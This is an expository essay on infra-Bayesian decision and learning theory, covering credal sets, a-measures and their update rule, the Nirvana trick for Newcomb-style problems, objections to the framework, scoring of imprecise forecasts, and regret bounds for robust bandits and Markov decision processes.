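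A partial hypothesis can also describe a random pattern. Suppose each even-numbered bit is a fair coin flip, whatever came before it. A bet that pays 1 if the second bit is 1 is worth exactly 0.5, and so is a bet that pays 1 if the second bit matches the first. A bet that pays 1 if the third bit matches the second could be worth anything from 0 to 1, because the odd-numbered bits may depend on earlier flips. The agent can assign exact values to infinitely many bets without choosing a joint distribution over sequences.

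In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says the agent doesn't average over the set because it is unclear how to do this when the space has infinitely many dimensions. The 2021 interview gives a more basic reason. An average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. For example, an even spread over all sequences treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. An agent with that belief would pay up to 0.5 for a bet that the next odd bit is 1, however many zeros it had seen.

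An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several partial hypotheses and a prior over them. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $\zeta_i$ and credal set $\mathcal{M}_i$, a payoff $f$ is worth

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{p\in\mathcal{M}_i}E_p(f)$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages across hypotheses. Suppose it gives equal weight to "the even bits are 0" and "all bits are fair coin flips". A bet that the first bit is 1 is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so it is worth 0.25 overall.

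### Models for an agent that acts

An agent that acts also needs hypotheses about how the world responds. An environment gives the chances of each next observation, given all the actions and observations so far. A policy gives the agent's next action after each history. Together, an environment $\mu$ and a policy $\pi$ determine a joint distribution over trajectories, $\mu^\pi$. A set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ therefore gives a credal set for each policy:

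$$\Lambda(\pi)=\text{the closed convex hull of }\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal{E}\}$$

The original posts call the map $\Lambda$ a belief function, and the later ones call it a law. The map is unrelated to the lower probabilities that are also called belief functions. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ whose lowest expected payoff over $\Lambda(\pi)$ is highest.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* treats the law as more fundamental than the set of environments, because different sets can give the same law. Suppose an agent will press one of two buttons. In one environment, either button lights a lamp, and in another, neither does. Adding a third environment, in which only the left button works, doesn't change the law, because the first two already allow either result for each button.

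Policies in this theory are deterministic, so an agent that wants to randomise has to use something in the environment, such as a coin. Its hypotheses can allow for the coin being biased or for a predictor seeing how it will land. A maximin agent therefore gets the guarantee that comes from tossing a fair coin only if it has reason to trust the coin.

### A-measures and infradistributions

Laws and credal sets are enough for choosing a policy at the start, but not for updating. A maximin agent that conditions every distribution on new evidence may abandon its plan, as it did with Ellsberg's urn. Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching more information to each distribution.

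An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution and $\lambda$ and $b$ are non-negative numbers. It gives a payoff $f$ the value

$$\lambda E_\mu(f)+b$$

After an observation, the scale $\lambda$ reflects how probable the observation was under $\mu$, and the constant $b$ reflects the expected payoff from the branches that didn't occur.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that gives each payoff the lowest value that any of its members gives it. In the original theory, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and it must include every a-measure that could be added without changing any of the values, so that two sets with the same values are the same set. A bound on the scales, or a slightly weaker condition, keeps the values from changing too abruptly. Normalisation requires a payoff of 0 everywhere to be worth 0 and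 a payoff of 1 everywhere to be worth 1. An ordinary credal set is the case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0, apart from the redundant members. Kosoy and Appel call this case crisp.

Kosoy prefers an equivalent description that uses only the values assigned to payoffs. These values must be monotone, so that a payoff that is never lower than another is never worth less, and concave, so that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values. Coherent lower previsions also have these properties, but they follow two further rules that an infradistribution can break. Doubling a payoff doubles its value, and adding a sure amount raises its value by that amount.

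One of Kosoy's examples has two possible outcomes. One a-measure puts a scale of 3 on the first outcome, another puts a scale of 1 on the second, and both constants are 0. An agent with half a unit can bet any part of it on the second outcome at even odds. If it stakes $x$, the result is worth $3(0.5-x)$ under the first a-measure and $0.5+x$ under the second. The lower of these values is highest when the agent stakes a quarter of a unit. With an ordinary credal set, the agent would do best to bet everything or nothing, because the lower expectation rises or falls at a constant rate as the stake increases.

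*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) likewise gives the constant as the reason infra-Bayesianism is more than an application of credal sets.

### The update

Suppose the agent observes an event $B$, and its plan would have paid $g$ if $B$ had not occurred. It updates each a-measure in three steps:

1. Keep only the part of the measure that lies in $B$.
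2. Add the expected payoff of $g$ outside $B$ to the constant.
3. Subtract the same number from every constant, then rescale everything, so that payoffs of 0 and 1 throughout $B$ are again worth 0 and 1.

For the urn, we need to follow only the two extreme distributions, one with no blue marbles and one with sixty. The table shows the a-measures after the first two steps and the value of each bet under them.

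| What yellow would have paid | Blue marbles | Measure on red | Measure on blue | Constant | Bet on red | Bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow would have paid 1, the lowest value is 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red, so the agent still prefers to bet on blue, as it planned. These values are already normalised. The agent would also turn down the trader who offered to swap its ticket on blue or yellow for one on yellow plus 0.01 units. If yellow would have paid nothing, the lowest value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so after the same news the agent prefers red, which also agrees with the best plan at the start.

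This agreement is general. Let $f_Bg$ be the payoff that equals $f$ if $B$ occurs and $g$ otherwise, and let $\underline{E}$ be the values before the update. The updated value of $f$ is

$$\underline{E}(f\mid B,g)=\frac{\underline{E}(f_Bg)-\underline{E}(0_Bg)}{\underline{E}(1_Bg)-\underline{E}(0_Bg)}$$

To update, the agent subtracts one number and divides by another, neither of which depends on $f$. It therefore ranks its remaining options as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start, so it is dynamically consistent even if its credal set isn't rectangular. Updating on two observations in succession also gives the same belief as updating on both at once, provided that $g$ stays the same.

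With a single distribution, $g$ cancels out and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. With a set, $g$ usually doesn't cancel, because the worst distribution depends on the payoffs both inside and outside $B$. The update fails if the denominator is zero, which means that no payoff the agent could get after seeing $B$ would change its worst-case expectation. This is the counterpart of conditioning on an event of probability zero.

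The updated values rank options, but they aren't buying prices. When yellow pays nothing, the last step multiplies the values by 3, so a bet on red is worth 1 and a bet on blue is worth 0, even though the agent isn't certain that the marble is red. If the agent had nothing else at stake and could buy the bet on red only after hearing "not yellow", it would pay no more than 1/3, as under the generalised Bayes rule. But if it had to choose between the bet and half a unit in cash, it would take the bet, because at the start the bet was worth 1/3, while half a unit paid only if the marble wasn't yellow was worth as little as 1/6.

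Two familiar formulas are special cases. If the excluded outcomes would have paid nothing, the updated value of a one-unit bet on an event is the old lower probability that both the event and $B$ occur, divided by the old lower probability of $B$. In the horse race, this gives 0.25 for horse $a$, which was too high as a price. If the excluded outcomes would have paid 1, the result is Dempster's rule. Kosoy has since acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update in 1993, in terms of preferences between actions.

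### Payoffs that can no longer occur

After learning "not yellow", the agent must still remember what yellow would have paid. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't answer Elga's objection about Sally, because it lets a choice depend on payoffs that are no longer available. It does give an exact way to calculate with those payoffs.

The dependence also affects how much weight the agent gives its hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian update reweights each hypothesis by how probable it made the observation. The infra-Bayesian update replaces that probability with the denominator of its update formula, which can depend on $g$. This denominator measures how much the expected value under the hypothesis can still vary with what happens after the observation.

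Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the urn. Under one, the sixty other marbles are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Under the other, there are exactly thirty of each. The agent then learns that the marble isn't yellow.

| What yellow would have paid | Weight on "unknown proportion" | Weight on "thirty of each" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

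Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence can thus end up with different weights because of a prize that neither can now win. The weights guide an agent's choices and should not be read as opinions about what the urn contains. An agent that wants to report its beliefs about the urn should also keep its original credal set.

The agent must also know what it would have done in the branches that didn't occur. Suppose it has to look at White's coin and can then either take a bet that pays 1 unit on heads or accept 0.4 units. If it would have taken the bet after seeing the other side, the bet is worth 0.5 before normalisation and the cash is worth 0.2. If it would have taken the cash, the bet is worth 0.2 and the cash 0.4. The update therefore keeps an agent to the plan of always betting, which guarantees 0.5, but it can also keep an agent to the inferior plan of always taking the cash,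 so it doesn't necessarily lead to the best plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, obtain consistency in a different way. Their agent keeps only some of the distributions in its set and conditions those on the news by Bayes' rule. Which ones it keeps depends on its plan and the options it had. Their main example is an urn like Ellsberg's. In the colours used here, red has a chance of 1/3 and blue has a chance of 1/4 to 5/12. Conditioning every distribution on "not yellow" gives red a chance of 4/9 to 4/7. To stick to its plan, the agent keeps only the range from 1/2 to 4/7 if yellow pays nothing, and only the range from 4/9 to 1/2 if yellow pays 1.

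An agent could satisfy both requirements by always giving red a probability of exactly 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option that pays 19/36 if the marble is red or blue. The best plan in each case stays the same, but red must now have a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1, so no single updated set satisfies both requirements.

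Hanany and Klibanoff's agent ends up with an ordinary credal set, which is easier to interpret than a set of a-measures. But the updated set may depend on which other options were available, while the infra-Bayesian update needs only the payoffs outside $B$. Their guarantee is also weaker, because their rule keeps the chosen plan optimal but may change how the agent ranks the other options. They show that no rule that ends in a credal set can satisfy many of the stronger requirements. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms for such updates, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other decision rules, including minimax regret.

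Both methods give up consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose before and after a signal about an Ellsberg urn. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, while most ambiguity-averse participants violated at least one. The theory predicts this, but the result doesn't settle which principle a rational agent should give up.

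### Predictors and the Nirvana trick

An agent that cares about branches that didn't occur has an advantage in dealing with someone who predicts its behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. A perfect predictor, Omega, has put the million in box B only if it predicted that the agent would take box B alone.

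A law can represent this directly, because it may assign any credal set to each policy. The policy of taking one box leads to a trajectory worth $1,000,000, and the policy of taking both leads to one worth $1,000. But a law built from environments can't do this so easily, because an environment responds to the agent's actions, and Omega fills the box before the agent acts. The agent can instead leave the prediction open:

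| What Omega predicted | Agent takes box B alone | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

A maximin agent with this table takes both boxes, because the lowest payoff is $1,000 for taking both and $0 for taking box B alone. The Nirvana trick replaces the two payoffs for a wrong prediction with an infinite reward, called Nirvana. A wrong prediction is then never the worst case, so the lowest payoff for taking box B alone becomes $1,000,000, while the lowest for taking both is still $1,000. The agent therefore takes box B alone. It doesn't expect to reach Nirvana. Omega is never wrong, so no observation will contradict the model.

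Kosoy admits that the trick was ad hoc at first, but later found a more natural form, in which a model can represent an impossible event by an empty set of next states. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the infinite reward follows from treating a wrong prediction as a contradiction. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses this idea in a model with a hidden state that records the predicted policy. The probabilities in its generalised distributions can sum to less than 1, and the missing probability is that of a contradiction. The model measures losses instead of payoffs, and a contradiction adds no loss.

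The post applies the same method to two other problems. In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance that termites will do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. An agent that pays on receiving the letter loses $10,990 on average, and one that refuses loses $10,000.

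In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing.

| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take box B alone | Take box B alone |
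| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect after learning that one took it. In all three problems, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best average result. This won't persuade someone who thinks it rational to take both boxes, because the model assumes that the prediction can't be wrong, while a causal decision theorist holds that the contents of the box are already fixed. The results show that the theory can represent the policy-based answer precisely, but they don't show that that answer is correct.

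The trick fails in one version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent and Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves B empty. The agent then never sees B full, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong and reach Nirvana. The worst case therefore includes this wrong prediction, and every policy seems to be worth at most $1,000.

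The condition that rules out such cases, which Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, is that what happens can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. A law that assigns trajectories directly to policies can still represent the transparent problem, but a model that responds step by step to actions can't. A finite version of Nirvana, in which the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 forever afterwards, is mathematically simpler and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. Under this version, the agent needs a substantial chance of proving a wrong prediction wrong, not just some chance.

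### Objections

Critics have asked why an agent should assume the worst about whatever it can't predict. Kosoy answers that maximin provides guarantees. If the true environment fits a hypothesis that the agent can learn, the agent eventually gets at least the payoff that the hypothesis guarantees. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee, although it would produce the same answer in Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions led to an infinite penalty.

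The prior also limits the pessimism. Suppose the agent gives 5% of its prior weight to a hypothesis under which a meteor may kill it whatever it does. Every policy has the same worst case under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't affect the agent's choice. This argument is weaker when some actions do slightly better in the disaster, because the hypothesis then counts in favour of those actions.

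A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that pessimism is a good rule of thumb only where things are already going well. Random damage nearly always makes a city worse but may make a minefield safer. An agent that expects the worst from anything it can't control would misjudge the minefield until it learned otherwise.

The post itself makes a more serious criticism of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which the agent's values depend on which computations the physical world is running, and a second copy of an experience adds nothing. Under the monotonicity principle, such an agent acts as if no event had negative value. Suppose it can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about every part of the universe it hasn't observed, so it assumes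 that vast numbers of identical tortures are already taking place there and that one more makes no difference. The ice cream is good, so the agent assumes that no copy of it exists yet, and accepts the offer.

The post argues that the problem arises whenever each further copy of a bad event matters less than the one before, not just under physicalism. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, and there are already a trillion, another copy adds about 0.0000005 times as much badness as the first.

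Kosoy replies that the argument also needs the assumption that anything might be happening somewhere unobserved. Physicalism includes this assumption because it gives the theory convenient mathematical properties. Kosoy conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but no one knows whether they are necessary. Kosoy adds that the theory is a research direction, not a design to build now. This reply successfully defends infra-Bayesianism in general, since a hypothesis can rule out the hidden tortures, but physicalism still leads to a conclusion that most people would regard as a reason to reject one of its premises.

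Another part of the programme, a logic of credal sets, has stalled. In 2021 Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a kind of synthesis of probability theory and logic. The intersection of two credal sets serves as "and", and the convex hull of their union as "or". Kosoy hoped this logic would provide a language for writing hypotheses and might be easier to compute with than classical logic.

In the resulting logic, "and" does not distribute over "or". The statements that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.5 and that it is "0 or 1" are compatible, because "or" takes the convex hull of 0 and 1, which contains every chance between them. But 0.5 is incompatible with both 0 and 1, so considering the two cases separately gives a contradiction. The result of "and" can also change abruptly. The intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 have one point in common, but they have none if the second starts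 even slightly higher.

Researchers later tried, with Kosoy's help, to develop the logic in full, but they ran into similar jumps in more general sets. They tested several mathematical settings for a version that could make statements about statements, and none worked. A simpler version works for finite sets and can describe many small models.

Kosoy has also doubted whether the theory needed its update rule. An agent that keeps to the policy it chose at the start needs only ordinary credal sets. The update rule lets an agent reconsider its choices as it goes and still follow that policy, but only if the agent knows what the policy would have earned in every branch that did not occur. Kosoy considers good learning algorithms more important in practice, and the early results on learning use a class of beliefs narrower than credal sets.

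## What an agent with partial hypotheses can learn and at what cost

A learning agent needs some way to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. With exact probabilities, it can score each forecast once it knows the outcome. The Brier score gives a forecast of $r$ a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. Someone whose probability for the event is $p$ then expects a penalty of

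$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $r=p$ and higher for every other report. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, because it gives forecasters a reason to report exactly what they believe.

### Scoring an interval

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts with separate lower and upper probabilities. Suppose a forecaster may report either an exact chance of rain or the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. The score must give the interval a penalty for rain and a penalty for a dry day. Let the penalty for rain be 0.36, which is also the Brier penalty for an exact forecast of 0.4. On a dry day, the penalty for that exact forecast is 0.16. If the interval's dry-day penalty is higher than 0.16, reporting 0.4 is never worse than reporting the interval; if it is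 lower, reporting the interval is never worse than reporting 0.4; and if it is equal, the two reports always score the same.

If the interval's penalty on a dry day is 0.16 or more, the exact forecast of 0.4 does at least as well in any weather, so a forecaster who believes the interval has no reason to report it. If the penalty is lower, say 0.15, someone who is sure that the chance is 0.4 has a reason to report the interval instead, because they expect a penalty of 0.234 for the interval and 0.24 for the exact forecast. Changing the interval's penalty for rain only changes which exact forecast creates this problem, and the same argument works for any continuous score that is strictly proper for exact forecasts.

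*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* offers a solution for forecasters who follow maximin, or who use it to choose among E-admissible reports. It replaces the single-number score with a list of scores in order of priority, where a later score counts only if the earlier ones tie.

James Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and also that a belief can be a set of probability functions. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify credal sets by their accuracy. It matters less to an agent that uses a credal set to avoid bad bets on thin evidence, since that agent never claimed that a set would score better.

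*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that honest imprecise forecasts are hard to elicit because a forecaster with a set of probabilities may be unable to say which report has the best expected score. In its scheme, the forecast's user first announces a rule for turning an interval into a decision, such as averaging its ends, and the forecaster judges its reports by the same rule. Any one rule leaves some intervals indistinguishable (0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 both average to 0.45), so the user picks the rule at random. This seems workable, but the forecaster's honesty now depends on its adopting the user's rule for resolving its indecision.

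### Forecasts that are too vague

Intervals can also be checked against a long record. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of interval forecasts imprecisely calibrated if

$$\sum_i \underline{p}_i\ \le\ \sum_i y_i\ \le\ \sum_i \overline{p}_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain a chance of 0.3 to 0.6 on each of 100 days passes if it rains on 30 to 60 of them.

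This test is easy to pass. A forecaster who always says "0 to 1" can't fail it. A forecaster can also pass while being wrong every day, for example by giving rain a chance of 0 to 0.1 on fifty days when it rains and 0.9 to 1 on fifty days when it doesn't. The lower bounds add up to 45 rainy days and the upper bounds to 55, and it rained on 50.

A learner therefore needs some penalty for vagueness. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, provides one for hypotheses that list the possible outcomes without giving them probabilities. In each round the learner sees a situation $x$ and predicts a set $\alpha$ of possible outcomes. If the true hypothesis allows the set $h^*(x)$ and the outcome is $y$, the prediction is correct only if

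$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x)$$

A prediction is overconfident if it excludes what actually happens, and underconfident if it allows something that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy gives the example of a car's motion. Physics doesn't determine what the driver will do, but it limits how far the car can get in the next second. A learner that allows a parked car to be a mile away one second later is underconfident, even though no observation will contradict its prediction.

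For any class of hypotheses with finitely many possible outcomes, the number of mistakes that the best learner can guarantee over $N$ rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, or equals $N$. The $\sqrt N$ growth never occurs when each hypothesis allows exactly one outcome.

A version of Kosoy's example of the middle pattern uses a building with infinitely many lamps. One is always on, and any other may be on or off at any time. In each of $N$ rounds, someone names a lamp and the learner predicts its state. The learner can answer "on or off" until a lamp has come up $\sqrt N$ times without being off, and then switch to "on" for that lamp. It makes at most $\sqrt N$ underconfident predictions about the lamp that is always on. Any other lamp can cause only one overconfident prediction, and only after $\sqrt N$ appearances, so the learner makes at most $\sqrt N$ of those. Over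 10,000 rounds that is at most 200 mistakes, and Kosoy's theorem implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

Partial hypotheses can make learning much slower, even when there are finitely many of them. With 1,024 hypotheses that each predict a single outcome, a learner can keep its mistakes to at most ten, because it can use each mistake to rule out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With 1,024 partial hypotheses, one about each of 1,024 lamps, nature can force 1,023 mistakes in about a million rounds, because seeing a lamp off rules out only one hypothesis and seeing a lamp on rules out none.

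The same problem appears in a task called apple tasting, where a learner finds out whether it was right only if it tastes the apple. Kosoy shows that every apple-tasting problem corresponds to an ambiguous learning problem with the same mistake bound.

### A market of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, deal with hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions. Their method runs an imaginary betting market, an idea that comes partly from the work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth. The market posts a distribution $M$ over the next outcome, and each bettor compares it with $\mu$, the closest distribution in its own credal set. After outcome $o$, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

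$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(o)}{M(o)}}+D^2(M,\mu),\qquad D^2(M,\mu)=1-\sum_{o}\sqrt{M(o)\,\mu(o)}$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome.

Suppose the market's chance of rain is 0.2 and a hypothesis allows only chances of 0.5 or more. The allowed chance closest to the market's is 0.5, so the hypothesis's bettor multiplies their wealth by 1.63 if it rains and by 0.84 if it doesn't. This bet is fair at the market's odds, but if the chance of rain really is 0.5 or more, the bettor gains at least 24% on average. A hypothesis that allows every distribution always includes the market's, so its bettor never bets and can't gain wealth from the hypothesis being vague.

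The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits on average whenever the market's odds fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. The bettor can never own more than the total wealth, which limits how far and how often the odds can fall outside that set. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared distances from the market's odds to the true hypothesis's credal set add up to at most 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

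Appel and Kosoy also add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Without it, overestimates could persist. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, the action actually earns 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor never bets against it, and the agent always earns less than predicted. With exact hypotheses this problem doesn't arise, because an accurate forecast of the outcome is also an accurate forecast of the reward.

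Although the hypotheses are sets, the market's odds in each round are exact. Chaining these odds together would define a joint distribution over whole histories, but the agent computes only the current round's odds. The accuracy bound does not cover the odds on questions that the true hypothesis leaves open.

### Regret against a guarantee

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions, or arms, whose rewards the agent has to learn by trying them. The name comes from slot machines. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with partial hypotheses, which later papers call robust bandits. A hypothesis $h$ gives each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ over outcomes. The agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which one, $h^*$, is true. Each round $t$ has three steps:

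1. The agent picks an arm $x_t$.
2. Nature picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and earns the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

Each arm has a guaranteed value under a hypothesis, and the best arm sets the standard for the agent:

$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}E_P[r(x,y)],\qquad V_h=\max_x v_h(x)$$

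Over $T$ rounds, the maximin regret is the shortfall from this standard under the true hypothesis:

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

An agent has learned what it needs if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. The regret can be negative, since the environment may be better than the worst case a hypothesis allows. Several hypotheses may be true at once, for example a vague one that guarantees 0.4 per round and a more detailed one that guarantees 0.6. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis will earn about 0.6 or more per round.

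Research on adversarial learning usually uses a different standard, comparing the agent with the single action that would have earned the most reward against the choices nature actually made. This standard can be far too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which every learner's regret against it grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, a lock might have thirty two-way switches, with one setting that gives a reward of 1 every time and others that give no reward and no hint. The standard compares the agent with one that used the winning setting from the start, but finding that setting takes about half a billion tries on average. If the agent's hypothesis is only that any setting may or may not give a reward, the guaranteed value is zero and so is the maximin regret.

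When the hypotheses are vague, an agent can meet the weaker standard and still earn less than it could. Suppose one arm pays one unit with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another pays one unit with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change arbitrarily within these ranges every round. An agent that always pulls the second arm has no maximin regret. But if the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, it earns on average 0.3 units less per round than it would by pulling the first.

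With so few arms, an agent doesn't have to accept this loss. Standard methods for adversarial bandits earn nearly as much in the long run as the best single arm would have. Since the second arm always earns at least 0.4 on average, such a method earns at least about that much in the long run, and more if the first arm is better. Robust bandits are useful mainly when there are too many arms to try separately and the agent needs to generalise from one arm to another.

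### Learning a total and leaving its parts open

Kosoy's main example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, but nobody can predict how people will choose between the beach and the cinema, and their choice may depend on the lights. A hypothesis therefore gives the expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road, but does not specify how the trips split between the beach and the cinema.

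The city wants to minimise the time drivers spend at red lights. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, the average wait is 7.5 seconds, because half of all drivers meet a red light and wait 15 seconds on average. If it is red for 60 seconds and green for 20, the average wait is 22.5 seconds. If the road to the beach has the first setting and the road to the cinema has the second, the worst case is that everybody goes to the cinema. The city needs to learn only the total number of leisure trips to calculate the total waiting time in that case.

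The hypotheses in this example are linear: each fixes the values of some expectations and leaves the rest free. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of linear hypotheses that are still plausible. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set. It then removes that part and selects again. The algorithm is pessimistic about the expectations a hypothesis leaves free, but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. The agent earns the guaranteed reward if the selected hypothesis is true, and otherwise gets evidence that narrows the set.

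The regret over $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The multiplier depends on the number of unknown parameters, but not on the number of arms. No learner can improve on $\sqrt N$ in general, because this limit already holds for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case. If there is a clear gap between the hypotheses that recommend different arms, the regret grows only logarithmically.

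Kosoy's result requires each hypothesis to fix expectations exactly. It therefore covers a belief like that of the director, who was sure only that the expected number of successful steps was 2, but not a simple buying price, which only sets a lower bound on an expectation. Kosoy found that simple problems in which hypotheses only put a lower bound on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

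### Which classes an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally when an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, by which they mean regret of at most order $T^p$ for some $p<1$. Their answer depends on whether hypotheses that promise more than the agent is getting would soon reveal themselves. Let $M(x)$ be the market's forecast for arm $x$, and let $D(M(x)\to h(x))$ be its distance from the closest distribution in $h(x)$. They define a coefficient

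$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon=\max_M\ \min_p\ \max_\mu\ E_{h\sim\mu,\,x\sim p}\big[V_h-E_{M(x)}[r]\big]$$

where $\mu$ must satisfy

$$E_{h\sim\mu,\,x\sim p}\big[D^2(M(x)\to h(x))\big]\le\varepsilon^2$$

The agent chooses $p$, the probabilities with which it tries each arm. An opponent then chooses $\mu$, a set of weights on hypotheses that sum to at most 1. The opponent favors hypotheses whose promised reward is far above the market's forecast, but it can put only a small weight on a hypothesis that the agent could easily distinguish from that forecast.

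The agent can learn at a power-law rate if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and a good enough estimator exists, such as the betting market. It can't if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the cost of estimation, the bounds on regret are:

| The coefficient shrinks as | Regret is at most of order | Regret is at least of order |
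|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | no bound from this theorem |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

The two bounds don't match, so the theory shows which classes an agent can learn but doesn't give the exact rate.

The theory also covers robust Markov decision processes whose credal sets the agent doesn't know. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps in an episode and $T$ episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

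$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. They scale rewards so that the agent can't count on more than 1 unit per episode. For a machine with two states, two possible actions and ten days per episode, this is $40\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall is guaranteed to fall to 0.1 units after 160,000 episodes. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$ and, on the same scale, would have needed four million. These are guarantees against the worst case, and an agent may well learn faster.

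The proof shows that an agent needs to learn only one lower prevision for each state and step to secure the guaranteed reward. Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a much weaker one that names a recommended action for every state and step. For that action, the weaker hypothesis gives a lower bound on the expected sum of the immediate reward and a value attached to the next state. It makes no prediction about any other action. In the factory example with two days left, such a hypothesis would put the value of calling the engineer to a broken machine at 0.90 units or more and make no prediction about waiting. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the weaker one, and an agent with low regret under the weaker one also has low regret under the original.

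None of this gives a practical algorithm. In every round the agent must find the best probabilities $p$ against all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, and Appel and Kosoy don't address how long that takes. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ for robust Markov decision processes.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

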